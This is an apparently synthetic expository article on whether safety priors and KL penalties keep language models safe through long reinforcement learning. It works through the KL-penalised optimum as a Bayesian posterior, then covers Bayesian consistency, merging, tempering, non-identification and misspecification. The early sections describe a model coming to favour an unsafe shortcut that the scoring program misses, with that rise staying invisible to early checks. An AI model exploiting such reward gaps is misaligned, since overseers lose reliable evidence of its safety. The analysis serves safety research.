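# Do Safety Priors and KL Penalties Survive Prolonged Reinforcement Learning?

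## How a penalty and a starting point are meant to hold a model in place

A safety prior is a language model's tendency towards safe behaviour before a given stage of training. A KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the model's reward during reinforcement learning, and it grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model. Both are meant to keep the model behaving well while reinforcement learning makes it better at earning reward. Researchers disagree about how much of either constraint remains after a long training run.

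The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities someone assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. The comparison is loose for a starting model but algebraically exact for the KL penalty, so one can ask about a trained model what statisticians ask about a prior, which is how much evidence it takes to overwhelm it.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

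A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this objective favours imitating whatever the text contains, including insults and falsehoods. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on demonstrations of helpful conversation.

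Reinforcement learning trains a model without demonstrations. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard case, in which the program extracts the final answer from a mathematical solution and awards 1 if it matches the correct answer, so the score contains no information about safety.

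Safety training can enter at any of these stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents to pretraining in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well or badly. They found that documents about misbehaving AIs made the resulting model misbehave more. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an OpenAI post of March 2026, tested such documents one stage later, in an extra round of text prediction between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers can also include refusals and honest answers in the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can teach safety too, when the reward aims at it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits and reported gains on dozens of benchmarks of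 aligned behaviour. A later run that rewards only working code or correct mathematics starts from the weights that all this earlier training produced.

### The penalised objective

A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a model produces in a given context. Write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began, though some developers swap in a newer copy as the run goes on. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

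$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples many responses from the model in training, takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that model than under the reference model, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The logarithms for individual tokens add up over a response, so an average of 0.001 nats per token comes to one nat over 1,000 tokens.

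The KL divergence is averaged over the trained policy's own responses, so it is asymmetric. It is large when the policy puts probability where the reference has almost none, but small when the policy only stops doing something. For example, if the reference adds a warning to half of its answers, a policy that never adds one but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

Training then aims to maximise

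$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the training prompts, where r is the reward. The coefficient β is the price of a nat in units of reward, and a larger β holds the model closer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward term is not enough alone. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

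With the penalty in place the best policy has a closed form. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. Treat the probability of each response as a separate variable, with the one constraint that they sum to 1, and attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

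At the best policy, then, reward minus β times the log-ratio comes to the same number for every response. If it did not, moving a little probability from one response to another would pay. Solving for the log-ratio gives r/β plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

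where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this maximum is the only one. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, describes the result as a reward-tilted reference: take the reference, multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β), and renormalise.

Suppose a prompt has a safe response and an unsafe one. The reference model gives the unsafe response with probability 0.001, and that response earns one more unit of reward than the safe one, perhaps because it takes a shortcut the scoring program doesn't detect. The formula then multiplies the odds of the unsafe response by exp(1/β).

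| β | Odds multiplied by | Unsafe probability at the optimum | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.96 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.999998 | 6.9 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the unsafe response from an occasional failure into the usual response. The change is this sudden because the penalty has a maximum. A policy that always gives the unsafe response is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, from the reference, and no policy can be further away. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving that far is 0.69 units of reward, while the gain is almost 1. The two responses become equally likely at a β of about 0.145. Starting from a model a thousand times safer, with an unsafe probability of one in a million, lowers that β only to about 0.072, because the maximum depends on the logarithm of the starting probability.

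### The same formula as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule. They assume that the reward is never above zero. Any bounded reward can be made to meet this assumption by subtracting its maximum from every score, which changes only Z. They then define a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", and stipulate that it has probability exp(r(y)) for a response y, which the assumption keeps between 0 and 1. Taking the reference policy as the prior over responses and conditioning on the event gives a posterior proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)), which is the best policy for β = 1. For any other β, the reward is first divided by β.

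In this reading, r/β is a log-likelihood, so it can be added to the prior log-odds, with both measured in nats. In the example, the log-odds of the unsafe response start at −6.9. At β = 1, one unit of reward adds 1 nat, which leaves the unsafe response very unlikely. At β = 0.1, it adds 10 nats, which raises the log-odds to 3.1, or odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of the unsafe response.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) restates the equivalence for agents, where the prior and posterior are distributions over whole sequences of states and the reward is summed over all steps. An unsafe habit that earns an extra 0.1 at each of ten steps therefore gets the same tilt as one that earns an extra 1 at the end.

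The Bayesian reading always holds as algebra, but its "evidence" is a stipulation about what counts as optimal rather than an observation. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the whole a generalised Bayes update. For long training, it matters more that nothing accumulates in the formula for π*, whereas in statistics a prior loses influence as observations accumulate, under conditions that theorems specify. Halving β doubles the evidence, just as seeing every observation twice would, but training for twice as many steps leaves the target unchanged.

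### What can wear away

People who say a safety prior is eroding may mean any of three things, and a developer can lose one while keeping the others.

The most visible of them is the explicit penalty, whose strength, β, developers choose. Lambert recounts that the first team to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL and let a controller adjust β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the model had moved too far and lowering it when the model had moved too little. Developers have since gone back to a small constant β, and many RLVR recipes use no penalty. The recipe for GLM-5 drops it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward,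 and they settled on β = 0. Newer agent recipes still limit the policy's drift from the slightly older copy that generated the latest batch of responses, but this does not tie the policy to its starting point.

A penalty can also be in the code but have little or no effect. Exact KL over whole responses is intractable, so programmers estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of doing so, and only one, which subtracts the plain log-ratio from the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the log-ratio directly into the loss function instead gives an average gradient of zero, so in expectation the run has no penalty, whatever the value of β. The version common in GRPO code trains stably, but its gradient is also biased, so a run that uses it does not optimise the intended objective, which the closed form describes.

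The starting weights matter even without a penalty, because training can reinforce only the responses the model samples. In the theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without KL regularisation collapses onto whichever valid strategies had the largest initial probability. With a penalty, the closed-form optimum preserves the reference model's ratio between any two responses that earn the same reward. If a model starts out solving a problem honestly nine times for every time it uses a dubious method, and both methods score 1, the penalised optimum keeps the nine-to-one ratio at any β. In the unpenalised analysis, the policy would collapse onto the honest method, or onto the dubious one if that had started ahead.

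Tendencies learned in pretraining are harder to express as a formula. They are stored in the same weights, but they matter because of how they generalise, meaning what the model predicts an AI would do in situations that no fine-tuning example covers. Korbak treats the pretrained model as the prior, to be conditioned on evidence about human preferences. The reference policy in a later reinforcement learning run is different and narrower, because supervised fine-tuning and perhaps earlier reinforcement learning have already changed it. A run can stay close to its reference on every training prompt while an older disposition weakens in other situations. It can also move far from the reference on mathematics problems without changing that disposition.

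### The optimum and where a run arrives

The closed form describes the best policy, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps towards it. Korbak and colleagues treat defining a target distribution and approximating it as separate tasks, and note that each can fail independently. Hwang and colleagues sample approximately from the target, π*, without training, by running many copies of a frozen model and pruning the unpromising ones.

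An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) connects the two. For any policy π, the amount by which its objective falls short of the maximum equals β times its KL divergence to π*:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

So maximising the objective is the same as approaching π*. But because the divergence from π* is multiplied by β, a policy within 0.01 of the best attainable objective can still be 10 nats from π* when β = 0.001. A run whose score has levelled off may therefore be far from π*, in which case the formula for π* is a poor guide to how often the model does anything unsafe.

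The two-response example shows how slow the approach can be. Write p for the current probability of the unsafe response and d for how far its log-odds have risen since the start. The gradient of the objective with respect to those log-odds is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-\beta d)$$

which reaches zero when d = 1/β, at the optimum. At the start p is 0.001, and the gradient is about 0.001. By the time p reaches one half, with β = 0.1, it is about 0.077, some 77 times larger. A run that is heading for 96% unsafe responses therefore spends most of its early steps looking almost exactly like the model it started from. Somebody who tests it then will find nothing wrong.

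Some real runs barely move the model from its starting point. *Closing the Loop* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In one successful run on school mathematics, KL from the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In four further runs with a very small learning rate, it was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Good behaviour after so little change mostly reflects the starting weights and is very weak evidence that they can withstand training.

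Slow convergence can also make the best response much less likely during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case with a single prompt and a base model that gives the best response at least one time in six. The model is trained by plain gradient ascent with exact gradients, and so no sampling noise. Average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value as the policy shifts towards responses that are merely better than average. The gradient that should bring the best response back almost vanishes as well. Getting within ε of the maximum reward takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε.

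A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent the probability of the highest-reward response from collapsing. For the policy to end up within ε of the maximum reward, β has to be of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back appreciably only after the collapse. (Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference repeatedly, which lets developers use a stronger penalty at each stage.) The theorem concerns the highest-reward response in one constructed example and does not directly address safe responses. It does show that a response can become rare during training even if it is common at the penalised optimum.

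### What it means for a safety prior to survive

A safety prior survives reinforcement learning if unsafe behaviour stays rare as training lengthens, including in situations that the training did not cover. This does not require a small KL, since a model can move many nats from the reference by changing its language or the layout of its solutions without doing any harm. Unsafe behaviour can also increase while KL stays small. At β = 1 in the worked example, the optimum is a thousandth of a nat from the reference, but unsafe responses rise from 1,000 to about 2,700 per million. Whether 2,700 counts as rare depends on what each response does.

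The phrase "as training lengthens" refers to a trend, because a single check may fall in the long period before the unsafe response becomes much more common. The clause about situations outside training is there because the penalty does not apply to them. The objective averages KL over training prompts, so a run on mathematics problems does not measure divergence on a request for medical advice or on an agent's handling of someone's passwords. Any restraint in those situations comes from how the weights generalise.

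OpenAI's midtraining experiment shows that whether the effects of safety training appear to survive can depend on how closely the test resembles that training. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on documents about well-behaved AIs and another copy on documents about badly behaved ones. Both copies then went through reasoning training with no safety component. Afterward, they still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores on realistic agent tasks were not significantly different.

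The same experiment included a third copy that was not trained on the documents. This control was needed because alignment scores improved during reinforcement learning on nearly all of the conversational tests. Good behaviour at the end of a run can come from the run itself, and only a comparison with a model that never had the prior can show whether the prior contributed.

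## When data overwhelm a Bayesian prior

In statistics, every new observation adds a term to the log-odds between two hypotheses, while the prior contributes one term that never grows. For two possible values θ₁ and θ₂ of an unknown parameter and observations x₁, …, xₙ,

$$\log\frac{P(\theta_1|x_{1:n})}{P(\theta_2|x_{1:n})}=\log\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i|\theta_1)}{p(x_i|\theta_2)}$$

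Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 99% of the time, and the prior odds are a million to one against its being fair, which is 13.8 nats in log-odds. Each head moves the log-odds 0.68 nats towards the biased coin, and each tail moves them 3.91 nats towards the fair one. If the coin is fair, the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of 1.61 nats per toss, which is the KL divergence between the two coins. About nine tosses therefore cancel the prior. Cancelling prior odds of a trillion to one would take about seventeen.

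If the prior probability that a coin is fair is exactly zero, no number of tosses can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, which leaves zero at zero. Cromwell's rule is therefore to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. When a parameter can take any value in a range, each single value usually has prior probability zero, so for the data to lead to the true value, the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of it. Someone whose prior is spread evenly over probabilities of heads from 0.9 to 1, and who tosses a fair coin forever, ends up certain that the probability of heads is 0.9.

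The penalised optimum in reinforcement learning obeys the same rule, because a response with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero at every β. But a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so a safety prior can make an unsafe response extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Developers who want a probability of exactly zero have to impose it by other means. Korbak and colleagues, for example, describe a target distribution that gives probability zero to any text with a curse word and leaves all other texts in their original proportions. The simplest way to sample from it is to discard any text with a curse word and draw again.

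### A strong prior and a fair coin

The beta distribution shows simply how a prior loses influence. A Beta(a, b) prior for a probability of success θ has mean a/(a + b), and after k successes in n trials the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier trials, a of them successes and b of them failures.

Take a Beta(99, 1) prior, which has mean 0.99 and the weight of 100 observations, and suppose that half of all observations turn out to be successes. The posterior mean is

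$$\frac{99+n/2}{100+n}$$

This is about 0.75 after 100 observations, 0.54 after 1,000 and 0.505 after 10,000. The prior density at 0.5 was about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which is tiny but still positive.

The posterior also narrows as data accumulate, so a prior can distort conclusions for longer than the mean alone suggests. After 1,000 observations, the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.515 to 0.574, which excludes the true value. After 10,000, the mean is less than half a percentage point too high, but this error is still about one posterior standard deviation.

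### Doob's consistency theorem

Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949 is the most general result of this kind. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. Let Π be a prior over the possible values of θ, and let the observations be independent draws from a distribution P_θ. Apart from technical conditions on the spaces involved and on how P_θ varies with θ, the theorem needs only identification, meaning that different values of θ give different distributions. Then there is a set of parameter values, to which the prior gives probability 1, such that for every θ₁ in the set and every neighbourhood B of θ₁,

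$$\Pi(B\,|\,X_1,\dots,X_n)\to 1$$

with probability 1 when the data come from P_{θ₁}. In words, the posterior piles up around the truth.

The proof rests on the fact that people cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move. Averaged over what a person expects to see next, tomorrow's posterior probability equals today's. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges. Its limit here is the posterior probability given the entire infinite sequence of data. By the law of large numbers, that sequence determines the frequency of every event and therefore P_θ, and identification then gives θ. The posterior given infinite data therefore puts all its probability on θ, and the posteriors given finite data converge to it. Miller notes that the hard part is the technical step of showing that the map from data to θ is measurable, and that Doob's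 original argument was "hardly even a sketch".

The theorem guarantees consistency only on a set of prior probability 1, and the prior itself decides which sets have probability 1. If a prior puts all its probability on a single value θ*, the theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong whenever the truth is anything else. For a finite-dimensional parameter and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume, but the theorem doesn't show whether a given value is among them. Lorraine Schwartz removed that uncertainty in 1965. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, her theorem gives consistency at a specified true value if the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of that value and if statistical tests can distinguish it from more distant values. The Beta(99, 1) prior meets the neighbourhood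 condition at every θ strictly between 0 and 1.

Doob's theorem does not give a rate of convergence, so it applies equally to a prior that takes ten observations to correct and one that takes a billion.

### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about forecasts rather than parameters. It doesn't require independent observations. Two people see the same endless stream of data and start with different probability distributions, P and Q, over all the ways in which the stream could go. Assume that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then the largest disagreement about any future event,

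$$d_n=\sup_A\big|P(A|x_{1:n})-Q(A|x_{1:n})\big|$$

goes to zero with Q-probability 1. If Q is the process that really generates the data, someone who starts with P comes to forecast as well as someone who knows the truth.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, goes through the proof. Let Zₙ be the probability that Q gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that P gave to them. Under P this ratio is a martingale, and it converges to a limit Z∞. The disagreement can then be written in terms of the ratio alone:

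$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\;\big|\;x_{1:n}\big]}{2Z_n}$$

The numerator goes to zero because the ratio converges, and the denominator stays away from zero with Q-probability 1. Informally, if no future data will much change how P and Q compare, their forecasts must be nearly the same.

The zero-probability rule enters through absolute continuity, which *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves is sufficient and essentially necessary for opinions to merge. In QuantEcon's example of opinions that fail to merge, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain of 75%, so neither ever updates. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart, and their disagreement about the long run stays at 1, the largest possible value.

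The theorem's condition excludes even a person with a beta prior who watches a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65, because the prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, which the coin produces with probability 1. The person's forecast for the next toss does converge to 0.65, but the forecast of the whole infinite future never merges with the truth. It does merge if the prior gives positive probability to the exact process that generates the data, for example when the truth is on a finite list of hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a prior of this kind to show how a learner who keeps seeing black ravens can learn whether all ravens are black.

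Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior on 80 coins, with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior. The disagreement was below 0.30 for only 14% of the coins after 500 tosses and for 68% after 2,000. The slowest cases were coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, where the optimist's prior density is tiny. An observation can even increase the expected disagreement. In a small example with five outcomes, the first observation raises it from 0.20 to 0.23.

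### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

For a coin of fixed bias, the result that does apply is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) traces it to Laplace in 1810, to Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and to Richard von Mises in 1931, with a first formal proof by Doob in 1949. Its conditions are narrower than those of Doob's consistency theorem, and its conclusion is much more precise. In the version given by *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024), the probabilities have to vary smoothly with θ, tests must be able to separate the true value θ₀ from values far away, and the prior must have a density that is continuous and positive at θ₀. The Fisher information I(θ₀), which measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks around the truth, must also be positive. Then

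$$\Big\|\,\Pi(\cdot\,|\,X_{1:n})-\mathcal N\!\Big(\hat\theta_n,\tfrac{1}{n}I(\theta_0)^{-1}\Big)\Big\|_{TV}\to 0$$

in probability. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and θ̂ₙ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value under which the data are most probable. The posterior turns into a bell curve whose centre and width depend only on the data and the model. The prior has dropped out.

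The prior drops out because the likelihood becomes much narrower than the prior as data accumulate. The log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its peak, and its curvature grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, so the posterior concentrates in a region whose width shrinks like 1/√n. A continuous prior density is nearly constant across so narrow a region, and a constant factor cancels when the posterior is normalized.

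In the Beta(99, 1) example, the prior takes many observations to become "nearly constant" across the posterior. At θ = 0.5 the prior's log-density has a slope of 196, and for large n the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.5/√n, so the log-density changes by about 98/√n across one standard deviation. That change is still about 1 nat after 10,000 observations, and it doesn't fall to a tenth of a nat until n is close to a million. In a simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013), by contrast, the bell curve was a good approximation after several hundred to several thousand observations. The theorem applies to both cases but doesn't specify how many observations either needs.

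If no value of θ is correct, the posterior can still become a bell curve, but it centres on the value whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence.

### Limiting the weight of the data

In all three theorems, n observations count as n observations. Statisticians sometimes weaken the data on purpose, usually because they suspect that their model is slightly wrong. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior:

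$$\pi_{n,\alpha}(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i|\theta)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1, ten observations count as one, so the data take longer to overwhelm the prior but still do. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (2023) reports that any fixed α keeps the centre of the limiting bell curve the same and divides its variance by α.

The outcome changes if α shrinks as data arrive. Suppose the total weight of the data in the coin example is capped at 100 observations, so α is 100/n once n exceeds 100. The posterior then stays at Beta(149, 51) however long the experiment runs.

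| Observations, half of them successes | Mean, full weight | Mean, α = 0.1 | Mean, weight capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.945 | 0.745 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.545 | 0.745 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.745 |

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem still holds under tempering if α shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so that the total weight αn grows without limit. If αn settles at a constant, they show for a broad class of standard models that the posterior converges to a distribution from the same family as the prior, as Beta(149, 51) is here. The total weight can be capped unintentionally. When they simulated a regression that left out a relevant variable and chose α by Bayesian cross-validation, α fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n.

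Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, recommend capping the weight of the data. They raise the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/c), so that the total weight of n observations approaches that of c observations but never exceeds it. In their example, experimenters are testing whether a coin is fair, but recording errors shift the frequency of heads to 0.51. With enough data, the ordinary posterior rejects fairness. With c = 1,250, the posterior continues to favour a fair coin, because the evidence against it never exceeds about a quarter of a nat. If the recorded frequency is 0.56 instead, the same cap allows about 9 nats, enough for the posterior to reject fairness. Under a cap, whether the prior survives therefore depends on the size of the discrepancy and, once n is much larger than c, hardly at all on the amount of data.

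### More training steps are not more data

A KL penalty with a fixed β puts reinforcement learning in the capped case. An ordinary posterior multiplies the prior by the exponential of a sum of log-likelihoods, which gains a term with every observation. In the closed-form optimum, r/β replaces that sum and does not grow with the number of training steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the reward can shift the log-odds between two responses by at most 10 nats, about as much as six tosses of the fair coin in the opening example.

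The new responses sampled and scored at each training step improve the estimate of which way to adjust the weights. If the scores are noisy, more of them also give a better estimate of a response's average reward, but that average enters the formula with weight 1/β however many scores there are. Ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, has the same structure: it minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared size of the coefficients. Ray and colleagues point out that this is a tempered posterior with λ = 1/(nα). Ordinary Bayesian updating (α = 1) therefore corresponds to a λ that falls as data arrive, whereas a constant λ caps the data at a total weight of 1/λ observations. The penalised objective has a fixed β, which corresponds to a constant λ.

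A long training run is more like a long computation than a growing data set. Statisticians often approximate a posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that moves among parameter values and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Running the simulation overnight instead of for a minute gives a better approximation but adds no data. KL-penalised training belongs to the other main family of methods, variational inference, which searches for the distribution closest to the posterior. Hwang and colleagues note that the proof of the closed form is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference. More training steps likewise bring the model nearer to a posterior that was fixed when training began.

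This argument describes the policy that training moves towards, but not how it gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they have no Bayesian explanation for an earlier finding, from an experiment with human feedback, that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. A fixed weight can also be large. At β = 0.1, it was enough to make the unsafe response the usual one in the two-response example. The cap only means that the result depends on β and the gap in reward, rather than on the length of the run.

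Multiplying the reward by a constant above 1 adds evidence, just as lowering β does. Ray and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the posterior shrinks to a single point at the maximum-likelihood estimate, which corresponds to the collapse of an unpenalised policy. Evidence also accumulates if developers replace the reference policy with the model they have just trained, because each posterior becomes the next prior and the same reward is counted again. Ten such stages at β = 1, each run to its optimum, produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1.

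## When a prior persists however much data arrives

The consistency theorems assume that the hypotheses predict different data, that one of them is true, that the prior puts enough weight near the true one, and that observations keep arriving whatever the learner believes. When one of these conditions fails, the prior can influence the conclusion forever, although the part of it that persists differs from case to case.

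### Hypotheses that predict the same data

If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, each observation adds zero to the log-odds between them, so a two-to-one prior is still two to one after a billion observations. Statisticians call such hypotheses unidentified. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that Bayes' rule still works here if the prior's probabilities sum to 1, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because the posterior for some quantities is identical to the prior.

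Suppose a thermometer with an unknown bias is in a room that is probably near 20°C, and its readings average 22. The readings determine only the sum of two unknowns, the room's departure from 20 and the thermometer's bias. Someone with normal priors centred on 20 degrees for the room and zero for the bias, each with a standard deviation of one degree, concludes that the room is at 21 and the thermometer reads one degree high. Someone who trusts the thermometer less, and gives its bias a standard deviation of three degrees, estimates that the room is at 20.2. More readings will never bring the two estimates together, and the first person's standard deviation for the room will never fall below 0.71 degrees.

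The first person's estimate did move, from 20 to 21. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that data can be informative about an unidentified parameter when the prior links it to an identified one, as this prior links the room's temperature to the sum. But the readings can't change what the prior implies about the room's temperature once the sum is known. The difference between the two unknowns is the kind of quantity Poirier describes. For the first person, it had mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41 degrees before any reading, and the readings don't change either value.

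Often the data can only narrow a parameter to a range, however large the sample. Suppose that 45% of the people in a survey answer yes, 15% answer no and 40% don't respond. Even with an unlimited sample, the share of everyone who would answer yes could be anywhere between 45% and 85%. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves for a broad class of models that, as the sample grows, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the range that the data allow and stays above a positive constant inside it.

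The prior determines the posterior's shape inside the range. If every share of yes among the non-respondents is equally likely under the prior, the posterior for the whole population ends up flat between 45% and 85%. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive the large-sample posterior for such problems, and *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites a simple example of theirs in which the limiting posterior is also flat and never narrows. A correctly computed interval can therefore mislead even when the sample is large. The central 95% of the survey posterior runs from 46% to 84%, which excludes the true share of 45% if every non-respondent would have said no.

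### When every hypothesis is wrong

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. More data usually weaken the prior's influence, but Jewson (2026) observes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that they generally do not repair a misspecified model. Suppose that a coin is fair and the model's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time. The fair coin is 0.020 nats from the first and 0.087 nats from the second, so each toss moves the log-odds towards 40% by an average of 0.067 nats. At that rate, about 210 tosses overcome prior odds of a million to one in favour of 70%. With further tosses, the posterior probability of the 40% hypothesis approaches 1, even though the coin is fair.

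In this example, the prior's lasting effect is to determine which hypotheses are considered. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the range of the prior and the process that generates the data. The set can contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it.

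The prior decides between hypotheses that are equally close to the truth only if they also predict the same data. If we replace the 70% hypothesis with 60%, it is as far from a fair coin as the 40% hypothesis is. Each head then moves the log-odds 0.41 nats towards 60%, and each tail moves them 0.41 nats back. The expected movement is zero, but the random fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of tosses and reach about 41 nats after 10,000. A million-to-one prior in favour of 40% contributes only 13.8 nats, so by then the 60% hypothesis is the more probable one with probability 0.37. After a million tosses that probability is 0.49. At almost any moment the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, but it keeps switching between the two forever.

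This matters when people use Bayesian methods to choose between models. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, warn that the choice can be highly unstable, even self-contradictory, when two misspecified models fit almost equally well. They recommend averaging the posteriors computed from many resampled versions of the data.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that if a single hypothesis θ* is nearest to the truth in KL divergence, the posterior for a smooth, finite-dimensional model becomes a bell curve around an estimate of θ*. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the smoothness conditions with convexity. The bell curve's width can still be wrong. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes normal data with variance 1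 and an unknown mean, while the real variance is σ². A 95% posterior interval has half-width 1.96/√n, but it would need half-width 1.96σ/√n to contain the true mean 95% of the time. If σ is 3, the posterior interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, at any sample size.

Convergence to the nearest hypothesis also needs stronger conditions than convergence to the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found a simple regression in which convergence to the nearest hypothesis seems to fail. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and let y be random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all with noise of the same variance at every x. The best hypothesis is the flat line y = 0, and the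 prior gives substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains it. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predict y badly.

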